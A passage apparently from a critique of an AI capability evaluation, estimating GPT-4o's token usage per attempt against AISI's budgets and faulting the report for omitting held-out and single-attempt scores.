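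The limits are in turns, but they can be roughly converted to tokens for comparison with AISI's budgets. An output of 3,500 characters is about 900 tokens, and a thought and a command might add 200. On each turn the model rereads all the earlier turns, so over 30 turns it rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29 = 435 turns. At 1,100 tokens each, that is about 480,000 tokens per attempt, or 2.4 million for all five. GPT-4o therefore reached 93% with at most about a twentieth of the 50 million tokens that AISI now allows for a single attempt, though on much easier exercises.

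The most serious omission is a score on exercises the team hadn't used for tuning, followed by the one-attempt score for this version. Without the one-attempt score, readers know that the better scaffold added at least 36 exercises but not how much the four extra attempts contributed. Anyone with API access could still measure both scores while OpenAI serves the August 2024 version.
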